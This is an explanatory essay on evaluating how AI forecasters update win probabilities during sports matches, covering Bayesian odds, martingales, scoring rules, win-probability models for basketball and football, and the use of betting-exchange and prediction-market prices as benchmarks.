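# Testing how AI forecasters update probabilities while an event is in progress

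## Forecasting an event that has already begun

An in-play forecast is a probability that someone gives for an outcome after an event has started and before anyone knows the result. Broadcasters publish these forecasts during football matches and on election nights, and bettors trade on them. When a forecaster gives several probabilities during one event, the changes between them can be wrong even if the first probability was sensible. For example, a forecaster may start with a reasonable probability before kickoff, then change it too much or too little after the first goal. We can use a toy game to explain most of the probability theory needed to detect these errors.

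### A game of three periods

Two equally good teams, Red and Blue, play three periods. Exactly one team scores in each period, each with an even chance, and the higher total wins. Red starts with a 50% chance of winning. If Red scores in the first period, Blue has to score in both remaining periods to win, which happens one time in four, so Red's chance rises to 75%. If Red scores again in the second period, Blue can no longer win and Red's chance is 100%. If Blue scores in the second period instead, the teams are level with one period left and Red's chance returns to 50%.

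A probability path is the series of probabilities a forecaster gives for Red, and a checkpoint is a moment when someone asks for one. The information set is everything the forecaster could know at a checkpoint. In this example it is only the score, but in a real match it also includes the clock, line-ups, red cards and injuries. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays past prediction-market questions to language models and defines the information set as all news articles dated on or before the day of the forecast, so each set contains the earlier ones. A probability is right or wrong only relative to an information set. For example, 75% is correct for someone who has watched one period, but not for someone who has also seen Blue equalise.

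Bayes' rule gives the size of each step. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1−p):

odds after the news = odds before × (chance of the news if Red wins ÷ chance of the news if Red loses)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The game has eight equally likely sequences of scores. Red scores first in three of the four sequences it wins and in one of the four it loses, so the ratio is 3/4 divided by 1/4, or 3. This raises the odds of a Red win from 1 (50%) to 3 (75%). Before Blue equalises, only the four sequences that begin with a Red score are still possible. Blue takes the second period in one of the three that Red wins and in the one that Red loses, so the ratio is 1/3 and the odds return to 1.

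Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds start at 0, rise by 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), then fall by the same amount. Log-odds are the natural scale for measuring a reaction because the same evidence always adds the same amount, whereas its effect in percentage points depends on the starting point. News that triples the odds raises a 50% chance by 25 points but a 90% chance by only about 6.

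When Red's chance of winning is 75%, it will be either 100% or 50% after the next period, with equal probability, and the average of the two is 75%. A sequence whose expected next value, given what is known now, equals its current value is called a martingale, and correct Bayesian probabilities always form one. A forecaster who expected to hold a higher number after the next period would have reason to raise the number now. Large swings are possible as long as they aren't predictable. Someone who jumps to 90% when Red scores first should expect to come down, since Red wins only three in four such games, and someone who rises only to 60% should expect to rise further. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use this property to build tests that compare how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls.

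### Calibration, scores and upsets

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that outcomes given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If Red wins half its games, a forecaster who gives Red 50% before every game is calibrated at kickoff. The same forecaster could still overreact during games, for example by giving 90% to whichever team scores first when the correct probability is 75%. The kickoff forecasts don't show how the forecaster responds to a score.

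A forecaster who gives Red a 50% chance at every checkpoint until the final whistle passes an ordinary calibration check at every stage, because Red wins half of all games. The forecasts also form a martingale relative to their own past. The fault appears only when the test brings in the information set by sorting the games according to who scored first. These forecasts lack dynamic calibration, a stricter property that requires every probability on the path to equal the true chance of the outcome given the information available at that point.

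Scoring rules penalise forecasters who fail to update. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) scores AI forecasters with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed, it is a penalty, which is infinite for someone who was certain and wrong. Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. After the first score in the toy game, the averages are as follows.

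| Probability given to the first scorer | Average Brier score | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| 90% | 0.210 | 0.655 |

The forecaster who jumps to 90% scores worse than the correct one, but better than the stubborn one and better than the 0.25 that everyone scored before kickoff. So scores that improve during an event are weak evidence of good updating, because even a poor response to new information usually scores better than no response.

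These are averages over many games, and a single game can give the opposite result. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested AI systems on World Cup matches. One system gave Brazil a 55% chance of beating Norway, with 25% for a draw and 20% for a Norway win. Norway won 2–1. Ding and colleagues sum the squared errors over the three results, which gives this forecast 1.005, while a forecast of one third for each result would have scored a better 0.667. The system afterwards labelled its own prediction "incorrect". But an outcome with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so one match cannot show whether 20% was the right probability. In the toy game, it would take about 33 games to distinguish a true rate of 75% from a claimed 90% at the usual threshold of two standard errors, and about 300 to distinguish 75%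 from 80%.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) argue that scoring an update against the final result requires a model to act as an oracle and penalises valid uncertainty. They instead compare changes in a model's forecast with changes in a human crowd's forecast. Their objection is right for a single question but much weaker over many, because a strictly proper score rewards the true probability on average, even if that forecast often scores badly by chance. The main drawback of scoring against outcomes is noise. Using a reference forecast reduces the noise but carries any error in the reference into the test.

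### Wrong start, wrong response

Overreaction means changing a probability more than the new information warrants, and underreaction means changing it less. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) measures both in an experiment whose simplest version resembles the first period of the toy game. Participants start from a known probability of 50% and see one signal, after which a Bayesian would assign some probability p. An answer further from 50% than p is overreaction, and one that stops short of p is underreaction.

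The known starting point matters because a forecaster outside the laboratory may start from the wrong probability, and then its probability after the news is a poor guide to how well it responded. The table gives five forecasters' probabilities for Red before the game and after Red scores first. A correct response multiplies the odds by 3.

| Before | After | Odds multiplied by | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
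| 50% | 75% | 3 | Correct throughout |
| 50% | 90% | 9 | Overreaction |
| 50% | 60% | 1.5 | Underreaction |
| 60% | 82% | 3 | Wrong start, correct response |
| 60% | 75% | 2 | Wrong start, underreaction |

The forecaster in the last row reaches the right figure because two errors cancel. The one who goes from 60% to 82% updates correctly on the news but still ends up too high at the second checkpoint. A tester who looked only at levels would record an overreaction, while one who counted percentage points would record an underreaction, because 22 points is less than the correct forecaster's 25. In log-odds, the forecaster who goes from 50% to 90% moves exactly twice as far as it should.

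A forecaster can also appear to overreact when it weighs the news correctly but gives too little weight to what came before, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. Augenblick and Rabin model it separately from misweighting the news. Suppose a forecaster halves the existing log-odds at each update. When Red scores first, it correctly moves from 50% to 75%, because the starting log-odds are zero and halving them changes nothing. When Blue equalises, it drops Red to about 37%, where 50% is correct. This looks like an overreaction to Blue's score, but the error comes from giving Red's earlier score only half its proper weight. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, note that the same error can make beliefs overreact to news while leaving them too moderate on average, and can even weaken a belief after supportive evidence.

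### How good AI forecasters are now

On single forecasts, the best AI systems are close to the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December that the professionals won the summer round by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates the points as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome to the bots' probability. A steady gap of 20 points is equivalent to one team giving the correct answer a 61% probability when the other gives it 50%, and a gap of 0.26 is equivalent to 50.13% against 50%. Individual professionals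 still took the top four places on the summer leaderboard.

ForecastBench has a similar history. Karger and colleagues originally found that superforecasters, people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments, were clearly ahead of every model. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with them. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute warns that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) states flatly that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but adds that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Red's 75%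 answers a conditional question, although answering it before the goal may well take a different skill from answering it afterwards.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices cannot resist an overreaction to salient news, because "it will move when the market moves". Good Judgment competes with AI forecasters for clients, and its argument from the professionals' large leads at Metaculus is weaker since the summer result there. Its point about anchoring is harder to dismiss. Before the World Cup matches, the probabilities of the four systems that Ding and colleagues tested correlated with the betting market's at 0.97 to 0.99, and none of the four had a better Brier score than the market. The systems did not necessarily copy the market, since one of them mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts and still came close to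 them. But accuracy at one moment cannot show whether a system weighs the evidence itself or repeats a price.

Most prominent comparisons evaluate forecasts from only one point in time. In its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus scored the forecast that stood when each question closed, and bots had an hour and a half to submit one. ForecastBench collects forecasts on a due date, and Ding and colleagues collected theirs about 24 hours before kickoff. But Ye and colleagues counted four benchmarks, out of nine earlier ones, that gave every model the same task at a fixed series of dates or stages of evidence. *WorldCupArena* (2026) also includes forecasts made during matches, and reports results separately by period of play and for the moments before and after goals.

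### Sport as a laboratory

Ding and colleagues give several reasons for testing forecasters on a football tournament. The outcomes do not exist when the model makes its forecast, so they cannot have leaked into its training data. They become known on a scheduled date and are hard to dispute. A liquid betting market also prices every match, which provides a strong benchmark.

Another advantage of in-play forecasting is that testers know when the news arrived. A goal is public and its minute is recorded, so a tester can ask for a probability just before and just after it and be fairly sure what happened in between. Yuan and colleagues, who work with questions on topics such as politics and technology, had to infer when news had arrived from forecasters' comments on Metaculus, then search the preceding week for a matching article. If the article is the wrong one, or the crowd had already read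 it, the measured response means little.

Betting prices also continue to be available during play. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) reports that in-play betting makes up around 60% of the sports betting market, and that exchanges, where bettors trade with one another, have substantial activity during elite football matches. Football has drawbacks as a test bed, however. A match averages only about three goals, so it offers few large pieces of news, and it has three possible outcomes because it can end in a draw. Sport is also unusually repetitive. Forecasters can use thousands of earlier matches to estimate how often a team leading by one goal at half-time wins, but they have no such record for a coup or a court case, so good updating in sport may not carry over to those events.

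## Calculating the probability a Bayesian observer would hold

In the toy game we could list all eight sequences of scores and count how many of them Red wins. Nobody can list every way a real match might finish, so a tester who wants the correct probability at a checkpoint has to estimate it with a win-probability model. The model's inputs are usually the score, the time left and some measure of the teams' strength. A good model's output is close to the probability a Bayesian who knew only those inputs would hold, and the change in its output between two checkpoints is about how far that Bayesian would move.

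### From past games to a formula

The obvious method is to find past games that were in the same state and calculate the share that the home team won, but this works badly when the state is rare. Deshpande and Jensen (2016), in *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning*, found only one game in seven seasons in which the home team trailed by 18 points after five minutes. The home team won, so this method would put its chance of winning at 100%. Maddox, Sides and Harvill (2022), in *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for National Basketball Association*, add imaginary games to the real ones. For a lead of 15 points or more in the first six minutes, they add 54 wins and 6 losses for the leading team, numbers based on a poll of 14 basketball experts. The trailing home team's estimated chance is then (1 + 6)/(1 + 60), or about 11%. That is much more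 sensible than 100%, but it comes almost entirely from the experts' opinions, so a tester who used it as a benchmark would be comparing the AI's judgement with theirs.

In 1994 the statistician Hal Stern proposed a formula that needs far less data. It treats the home team's lead as a random walk, which drifts steadily in favour of the better team while also moving up and down at random. Polson and Stern (2015), in *The implied volatility of a sports game*, derive the win probability from this assumption. The final margin has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Part-way through the game, the expected final margin is the current lead plus whatever the better team should gain in the time left. The uncertainty around it shrinks with the square root of the time left, because it is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that builds up in proportion to time. The home team's chance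 of finishing ahead is:

P = Φ((lead + (1−t)μ) / (σ√(1−t)))

- P is the probability that the home team wins.
- The lead is the home team's current lead in points, negative if it is behind.
- t is the fraction of the game already played, from 0 to 1.
- μ is the number of points by which the home team should win on average, judged before the game.
- σ is the standard deviation of the final margin around that average.
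- Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

For a basketball example, we need values for μ and σ. Stern put the home advantage at five or six points, according to *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for college basketball* (Maddox et al., 2022). Andrew Gelman uses a σ of about 14 points in *The New York Knicks and the martingale property of calibrated probability forecasts*. That is close to the root-mean-square final margin of 13.15 points that Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015) report from 11,744 NBA games.

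Suppose μ is 5, σ is 14 and the home team leads by 4 points after three of the four quarters. On average, it should gain another 1.25 points in the last quarter, so its expected final margin is 5.25. The standard deviation of the change in margin over that quarter is 14 × √0.25, or 7 points. The probability that the home team wins is therefore Φ(5.25/7) = Φ(0.75), or 77%. The table gives the same calculation at other times and shows how the probability changes if the home team scores a three-point basket.

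| Time | Home team leads by 4 | Home team leads by 7 |
|---|---|---|
| End of first quarter | 74% | 81% |
| End of third quarter | 77% | 88% |
| One minute left | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The basket adds 0.43 to the log-odds at the end of the first quarter and 0.77 at the end of the third. A forecaster who changed the log-odds by the same amount after every three-pointer would therefore overreact early or underreact late.

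Stern checked the formula against 493 NBA games. When the teams are equal, it implies that the team ahead at half-time wins three games in four. Chatterjee, Handcock and Simonoff (1995), in *Winning a game by halftime*, explain why. Half the time the same team wins both halves, and so wins the game. The rest of the time the teams win one half each, and either is equally likely to have won its half by more. In Stern's data the half-time leader won 74.8% of games. Leaders after one quarter won 66.7%, compared with 66.7% under the formula, and leaders after three quarters won 82.1%, compared with 83.3%. These results agree well with the formula but could not have revealed a small error in it. With 493 games, the standard error is about two percentage points. Real teams are also unequal, which should push the leader's record somewhat above the figures for equal teams.

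The random walk is a reasonable approximation in basketball because a game has so many scores, about 94 in Clauset and colleagues' data. It is worse at the very end, when the result may depend on who has the ball, which the formula does not include. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) single out the closing stages as the point where such formulas fail. Polson and Stern consider the normal distribution most doubtful in low-scoring sports such as football.

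### Counting the goals still to come

For football, modelling the goals themselves works better. If goals arrive at random at a steady average rate, the number still to come has a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k more goals is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the expected number of remaining goals.

Take a match that is 0–0 with 30 minutes left, and suppose each team can expect another 0.5 goals. Each then has a 60.7% chance of scoring no more goals, 30.3% of scoring one, 7.6% of scoring two and 1.4% of scoring three or more. If the teams score independently of each other, the chance that they score the same number from here is:

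0.607² + 0.303² + 0.076² + … = 46.6%

The probability of a draw is 46.6%. The teams are evenly matched, so each has half of the remaining 53.4%, and the home team's chance of winning is 26.7%.

Now the home team scores. It will win if it outscores the away team in the rest of the match, which has a 26.7% chance, or if it matches them, which has a 46.6% chance. Its probability of winning therefore rises to 73.3%. The probability of a draw falls to 20.8%, and that of an away win to 5.9%.

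The probability also changes as time passes without a goal. If the match is still 0–0 after another 15 minutes, each team can expect only 0.25 more goals, and the home team's chance of winning has fallen from 26.7% to 17.7%. A forecaster who stayed at 27% because nothing had happened would be underreacting.

In this example the scoring rates are assumptions. Robberechts, Van Haaren and Davis (2019), in *Who Will Win It?*, estimate them from the state of the match. They divide each match into 100 equal intervals and estimate each team's chance of scoring in each interval that remains. This gives a distribution of future goals very close to the Poisson, which they add to the current score to get the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The model has eight inputs:

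- the share of the match already played
- the score difference
- the difference in the teams' Elo ratings, which measure strength from past results
- the number of goals the team has scored
- its yellow cards
- the difference in red cards
- its recent successful passes into the attacking third of the pitch
- the share of recent duels (contests for the ball) that it won

The weight on each input can change during a match, but only gradually. Data on later red cards therefore help the model estimate the effect of one in the first minute, when they are very rare. The model is Bayesian in that it starts with a probability distribution for each weight and updates that distribution with match data. *A Bayesian Approach to In-Game Win Probability*, a 2021 summary of a revised version, adds further inputs, including the scoring chances a team has created.

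Robberechts and colleagues trained the 2019 model on 5,967 matches from seven European leagues and tested it on 2,227 matches from the following season. They measured its calibration and its ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score that places a draw between a home win and an away win. They also tested three models like those used for American sports, which predict the result directly instead of counting goals. Only the goal-counting model was well calibrated for wins, draws and losses. The others had particular trouble with draws. On the 48 group matches of the 2018 World Cup, FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were better than the model's early in matches, because the website had better team ratings, and about as good near the end.

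These are good results for a model of football, but neither check isolates the change in probability when a team scores.

### The response slope

Suppose a forecaster gives the home team 30% at 0–0 and 65% after the goal, where the Poisson model gives 26.7% and 73.3%. The response slope is the forecaster's change in log-odds divided by the model's:

- Model: ln(0.733/0.267) − ln(0.267/0.733) = 1.01 − (−1.01) = 2.02
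- Forecaster: ln(0.65/0.35) − ln(0.30/0.70) = 0.62 − (−0.85) = 1.47
- Response slope: 1.47 ÷ 2.02 = 0.73

The forecaster's update was about 73% as large as the model's, so by this measure it underreacted. An update as large as the model's would have taken it from its own starting probability of 30% to 76%.

The slope does not account for the starting probability. A forecaster who went from 20% to 65% would have an almost perfect slope of 0.99, even though the forecasts were too low both before and after the goal.

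A different starting level may also mean that the forecaster disagrees with the model about how often the teams score. A forecaster who expects each team to score another 0.65 goals, rather than the model's 0.5, should give the home team a 30% chance of winning at 0–0 and 70% after it scores. This forecaster has updated perfectly given their own view of the teams, but their slope against the model is 0.84. So more than half of the apparent underreaction in our example could come from a disagreement that existed before the goal.

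In football, a tester also needs the probabilities of a draw and an away win, because the slope for a home win doesn't show how the forecaster updated them. If the forecaster began with 40% for a draw and 30% for an away win, then gave 10% and 25% after the goal, its slope for the home win would still be 0.73. Its slope would be 1.49 for the draw, which is an overreaction, and only 0.14 for the away win.

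### Where the benchmark breaks

Different models, or different settings of the same model, can lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecaster. Polson and Stern apply Stern's formula to the 2013 Super Bowl, in which the Baltimore Ravens started as four-point underdogs and led by 15 at half-time. They work out a σ of 10.6 points from the pre-game odds, and the formula then gives the Ravens a 35% chance of winning at the start and 96% at half-time. Betting prices implied 38% and about 90%, a response slope of 0.72, which looks like a clear underreaction. But Robberechts and colleagues cite earlier work by Stern that put σ at around 14 points for professional American football. With that value, the formula gives 39% and 91%, and the slope for the same prices is 0.99.

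Some models are also built to react at the wrong speed. *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for college basketball* describes a model that averages the pre-game probability with an estimate from the score, weighting the score estimate by the fraction of the game played. A quarter of the way through, the model would give only 57.5% to a team that began at 50% and whose lead suggests 80%. A forecaster who responded correctly would seem to overreact by comparison. In their NBA paper, Maddox and colleagues got a better Brier score by giving large leads more weight, which suggests that the simple average was too slow. Shimizu and Yamanobe (2026), in *Real-time Win Probability and Latent Player Ability via STATS X*, use a similar weighting by time, which they call ad hoc, and leave the calibration of the resulting probabilities to future work.

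*Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) examines a basketball model with the opposite fault. The model has no input for the time left, so it gives a five-point lead the same weight in the first quarter as with ten seconds to go, and its early probabilities swing too widely. A model's probability can also jump for no reason. In their 2021 summary, Robberechts and his co-authors point to a published American football model that gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tied game with 5:01 left and a 76.69% chance one second later. A forecaster who sensibly left their probability unchanged over that second would have a response slope of zero.

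Comparisons between published models have not settled which is best. Maddox and colleagues found that the broadcaster ESPN's NBA model had a slightly better Brier score than theirs over two seasons, 0.1582 against 0.1598, although theirs did better at several points in the fourth quarter. They had chosen some of their model's settings to fit the same two seasons, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. Inpredictable's *Judging Win Probability Models* (2018) reported a score of 0.162 for its own model against 0.166 for ESPN's, and concluded that ESPN's was too reactive early in games. In a 2019 game between Chicago and Charlotte that Maddox and colleagues examined, the models differed most in the early stages and hardly at all in the fourth quarter.

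Two models can have nearly the same Brier score and still differ in ways that matter for a test of updating. Being wrong by four percentage points at every moment raises a model's average score by only 0.0016 (0.04 squared), which is the gap between ESPN's model and Maddox and colleagues'.

All plays in a game share the same final result, so more data helps less than one might expect. Brill and colleagues measured this effect with a simplified version of American football in which the ball moves one step left or right at random. The game is simple enough that they could calculate the true win probability at every moment. They simulated 4,101 games of 56 plays each, to match a real data set, and trained a standard machine-learning model to predict the winner from the state of play. The roughly 230,000 plays were only as informative as 56% of that number would be if their results were independent.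 With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%.

Researchers usually measure a model's uncertainty by refitting it many times on random resamples of the data. When Brill and colleagues did this in the simplest way, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 60% of the time. To reach 90%, the intervals had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average. They expect real American football to be harder because it has many more possible situations.

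An error of this size matters less when the news is a goal than when it is minor. If both of the model's probabilities in our football example could be wrong by three percentage points, the forecaster's slope of 0.73 could be anything from 0.63 to 0.85, which is still an underreaction. But if a piece of news should move a probability from 50% to 53%, the error could be as large as the effect. This problem is smaller for models that count goals or simulate individual plays, because each goal or play is a separate observation, but these models depend on stronger assumptions about how a game unfolds.

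Even a perfectly estimated model is the wrong benchmark for a forecaster who knows something the model leaves out. Models rely heavily on the score, which was the most important input in one model of American football that Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen (2023) review in *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation*. The Robberechts model doesn't include which players are on the pitch or whether a team has a good chance to score at that moment. When the referee awards the home team a penalty, a sensible forecaster immediately raises its probability of a home win, while the model's probability barely changes until the goal. The forecaster's probability then rises less than the model's when the penalty goes in, so a tester who measured only the change at the goal would mistake the earlier reaction for an underreaction.

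Injuries can have the same effect. Suppose the home team loses its goalkeeper as it scores, and the away team's expected remaining goals rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The correct probability of a home win is then 62% instead of 73.3%. Against that figure, the forecaster who went from 30% to 65% has a slope of 0.97. Over many matches, such information should largely average out if it is unrelated to the goals. But a change of tactics caused by a goal would bias the slope however many matches the tester collected.

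## Using in-play betting prices as a benchmark

Bettors can see events that a win-probability model leaves out, such as a goalkeeper's injury or a penalty, and they adjust the odds they will accept. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* compared several goal-scoring models with prices on Betfair, the largest betting exchange, at every minute of 280 Premier League matches. Betfair's prices beat all the models, including those that started each match from Betfair's own pre-match probabilities. However, much of that lead depends on how the paper timed the prices. Prices also reflect things other than probability, so a tester has to convert them to probabilities carefully.

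### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the total that a winning £1 bet pays back, including the stake. At odds of 4, a bettor breaks even by winning one time in four, so the inverse of the odds, 25%, is a first estimate of the probability. This estimate is usually too high with a bookmaker's odds, because bookmakers profit by offering less than fair odds. The inverses for all possible outcomes therefore add up to more than 100%, a total that bettors call the overround.

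Suppose the home team has just taken a 1–0 lead with 30 minutes left, and a bookmaker offers 1.30 on a home win, 4.50 on a draw and 13 on an away win. The probabilities implied by these odds add up to 106.8% (the overround), so the bookmaker expects to keep about 6.4% of the money staked (1 − 1/1.068). The table shows three ways of removing that margin.

| Outcome | Odds | Inverse | Proportional | Shin | Power |
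|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.30 | 76.9% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.9% |
| Draw | 4.50 | 22.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Away win | 13.00 | 7.7% | 7.2% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| Total | | 106.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The proportional method divides the inverse of each outcome's odds by the overround. It assumes that bettors lose the same share of their stakes on every outcome, which is often false. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, used this method on bookmakers' closing odds for 84,230 European matches. Bets with an average estimated probability of 14% paid back 83 cents per dollar, while those with an average of 63% paid back 98 cents. This pattern, called the favourite–longshot bias, implies that the 14% outcomes happened about 12% of the time.

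The other two methods take more of the margin from longshots. The power method raises every inverse to the same power, here 1.1, chosen so that the total is 100%. Shin's method assumes that some bettors have inside information and solves for the share of such bettors that would explain the margin, here 3.6%. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) found evidence against this assumption in 90,014 matches, because odds with a smaller margin weren't less accurate, as the assumption implies they should be. The paper's new method, which lowers each inverse by the same number of standard errors, beat the existing methods for most of the five bookmakers studied.

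The choice matters most for unlikely outcomes. The away win's 7.2% and 6.0% differ by about 0.2 in log-odds, which could be much larger than the effect of a minor piece of news. A tester also can't assume that every market has the same bias. Hegarty and Whelan found no such bias in Asian handicap bets on the same matches. These bets deduct goals from the stronger team before they are settled, and if anything they showed a weak bias in the opposite direction.

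### Back and lay prices

On an exchange, bettors can back an outcome or lay it, which means betting against it. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Whelan (2026) gives the example of a match between Germany and Italy in which bettors could back Italy at 4.3 or lay it at 4.4. These odds imply probabilities of 23.3% and 22.7%, with a midpoint of 23.0%.

Betfair's margin is much smaller than a bookmaker's, because it charges a commission on winnings instead, typically 2%. The back odds for the three results were 1.93, 3.9 and 4.3, and their inverses sum to 100.7%. Whelan took the last traded prices before kick-off in 200,622 matches and divided each inverse price by the sum for its match, which was already very close to 100%. Whelan found no significant bias in the resulting probabilities.

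During a match, the midpoint between the back and lay prices is a better benchmark than the last traded price. A trade can take place at either the back or the lay odds, so Italy's probability could appear to move from 22.7% to 23.3% when nothing had happened. Odds also move in fixed steps, which are 0.01 for odds below 2.0. The two shortest odds available are therefore 1.01 and 1.02, which imply probabilities of 99.0% and 98.0%. That one-point difference is 0.69 in log-odds, larger than the 0.43 change from a three-point basket in the first quarter of the basketball example, so a response slope measured this close to certainty means very little.

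The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a midpoint price of 62 cents can be read as a 62% probability. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) points out that this is strictly true only if traders are indifferent to risk and we ignore the time value of money. The time value is negligible over a two-hour match, but traders' attitudes to risk may still make the price differ from the probability.

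### What happens around a goal

Betfair suspends trading after goals, penalties and red cards, and cancels all unmatched bets. The first prices after trading resumes may come from very few bettors. While the market is open, Betfair holds each in-play bet for a few seconds before processing it, which gives people time to cancel their unmatched bets when something happens. *Why is there a delay when placing bets?*, a help page from the trading software maker Bet Angel, quotes Betfair as saying the delay is usually one to nine seconds.

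Without a delay on in-play bets, a spectator in the stadium could accept offers from people watching a delayed broadcast who didn't yet know about a goal. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, calls this courtsiding. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* found that when Betfair lengthened its delays, the gap between back and lay odds narrowed and more money was on offer.

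Polymarket has a similar rule for some sports markets. According to its *Order Lifecycle*, an order that would trade immediately is delayed, and the trader cannot cancel it during the delay, but people with offers already on the book can still withdraw them. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reported that Crypto.com's three-second delay did not apply to market makers, the firms that continuously offer prices to other traders.

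For a short time after a goal, there is either no current price or an unreliable one, and the last traded price may date from before the goal. If a tester used a price from before the goal as the benchmark, a forecaster who correctly raised the home team's probability from 27% to 73% would appear to have changed the forecast for no reason.

### Makers, takers and late longshots

Even a current price can differ from the best available probability. In Whelan's model of a betting exchange, people disagree about a team's chances but are right on average. Makers post offers and wait for someone to accept them. Takers accept offers already posted, getting worse odds but avoiding the risk of being left without a bet. People with the strongest opinions become takers, those with milder opinions become makers, and those near the average may not bet.

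In the model, takers accept odds that require them to win slightly more often than they do to break even, and the gap is about the same number of percentage points for every bet. If the gap is one point, a taker with a 10% chance of winning needs 11% to break even and loses about 9% of the stake on average. A taker with a 90% chance needs 91% and loses about 1%. Takers therefore lose the largest share of their stakes on longshots, even though nobody in the model prefers longshots. The midpoint between the back and lay probabilities stays very close to the true chance.

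That result depends on the average opinion being right and on how people bet. Whelan cites a 2006 model by Charles Manski in which risk-neutral traders who stake all their money can push a price well away from their average belief. Later theorists showed that the price equals the average belief if traders have a particular attitude to risk (logarithmic utility) and their beliefs are spread symmetrically.

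Whelan tested the model on Betfair's second-by-second records of more than 200,000 football matches from 2022 to 2024, which usually identify the maker and the taker. On bets placed just before kick-off, takers lost 2.5% on average and makers gained 0.6%. Takers lost most on longshots, as the model predicted. Bets placed 15 minutes into the match followed almost the same pattern.

In the second half, by contrast, longshots did steadily worse, and makers who backed them also began to lose heavily, which the model doesn't predict. By 105 minutes after kick-off, or about the 87th minute of play, takers lost about 70% of their stakes on the least likely tenth of outcomes. At that rate of loss, an outcome priced at 3% happens about 1% of the time. This is an error of only two percentage points but more than 1 in log-odds. Meanwhile, takers who bet on strong favourites made small profits.

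Whelan suggests that people betting in a hurry overestimate the chance of a late comeback. A general liking for longshots is a less convincing explanation, because it should also have shown up before kick-off. Whatever the cause, if a forecaster gives a losing team a 1% chance of winning in the 87th minute and the price implies 3%, the forecaster is probably closer to the truth.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

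Sports trading on the two prediction markets grew very large in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *America’s new love affair with gambling drives Kalshi to $871 million haul*, reported that Kalshi handled $871 million on Super Bowl Sunday. Sacra's *Kalshi at $3.5B/year* puts trading on the two platforms at $13 billion in June, during the World Cup. Individual games may still see little trading. Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets*, found that inconsistent prices within a single market typically disappeared in 3.6 seconds, but that little money was available at the quoted prices.

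*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) provides the best evidence on accuracy. It compares Kalshi's minute-by-minute prices in 1,438 NBA games between April 2025 and May 2026 with a win-probability model based on the closing pre-game price and the state of play. The midpoint between Kalshi's live bid and ask prices was about as accurate as the model. Both had a Brier score of 0.164, compared with 0.211 for the closing pre-game price. However, Kalshi's prices moved only about 0.64 times as much as the model's probabilities in the same minute, and the shortfall was larger when trading was thin. The later price movements were predictable, but anyone trying to profit from them by buying at the ask and selling at the bid would have lost money. A slightly wrong price can therefore persist because trading costs make it unprofitable to correct.

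*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examines 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey. Between four hours and half an hour before a market closed, prices closely matched how often teams won. Prices seemed badly wrong in the last ten minutes, when hockey teams priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that traders holding losing bets overpay for insurance on the other team.

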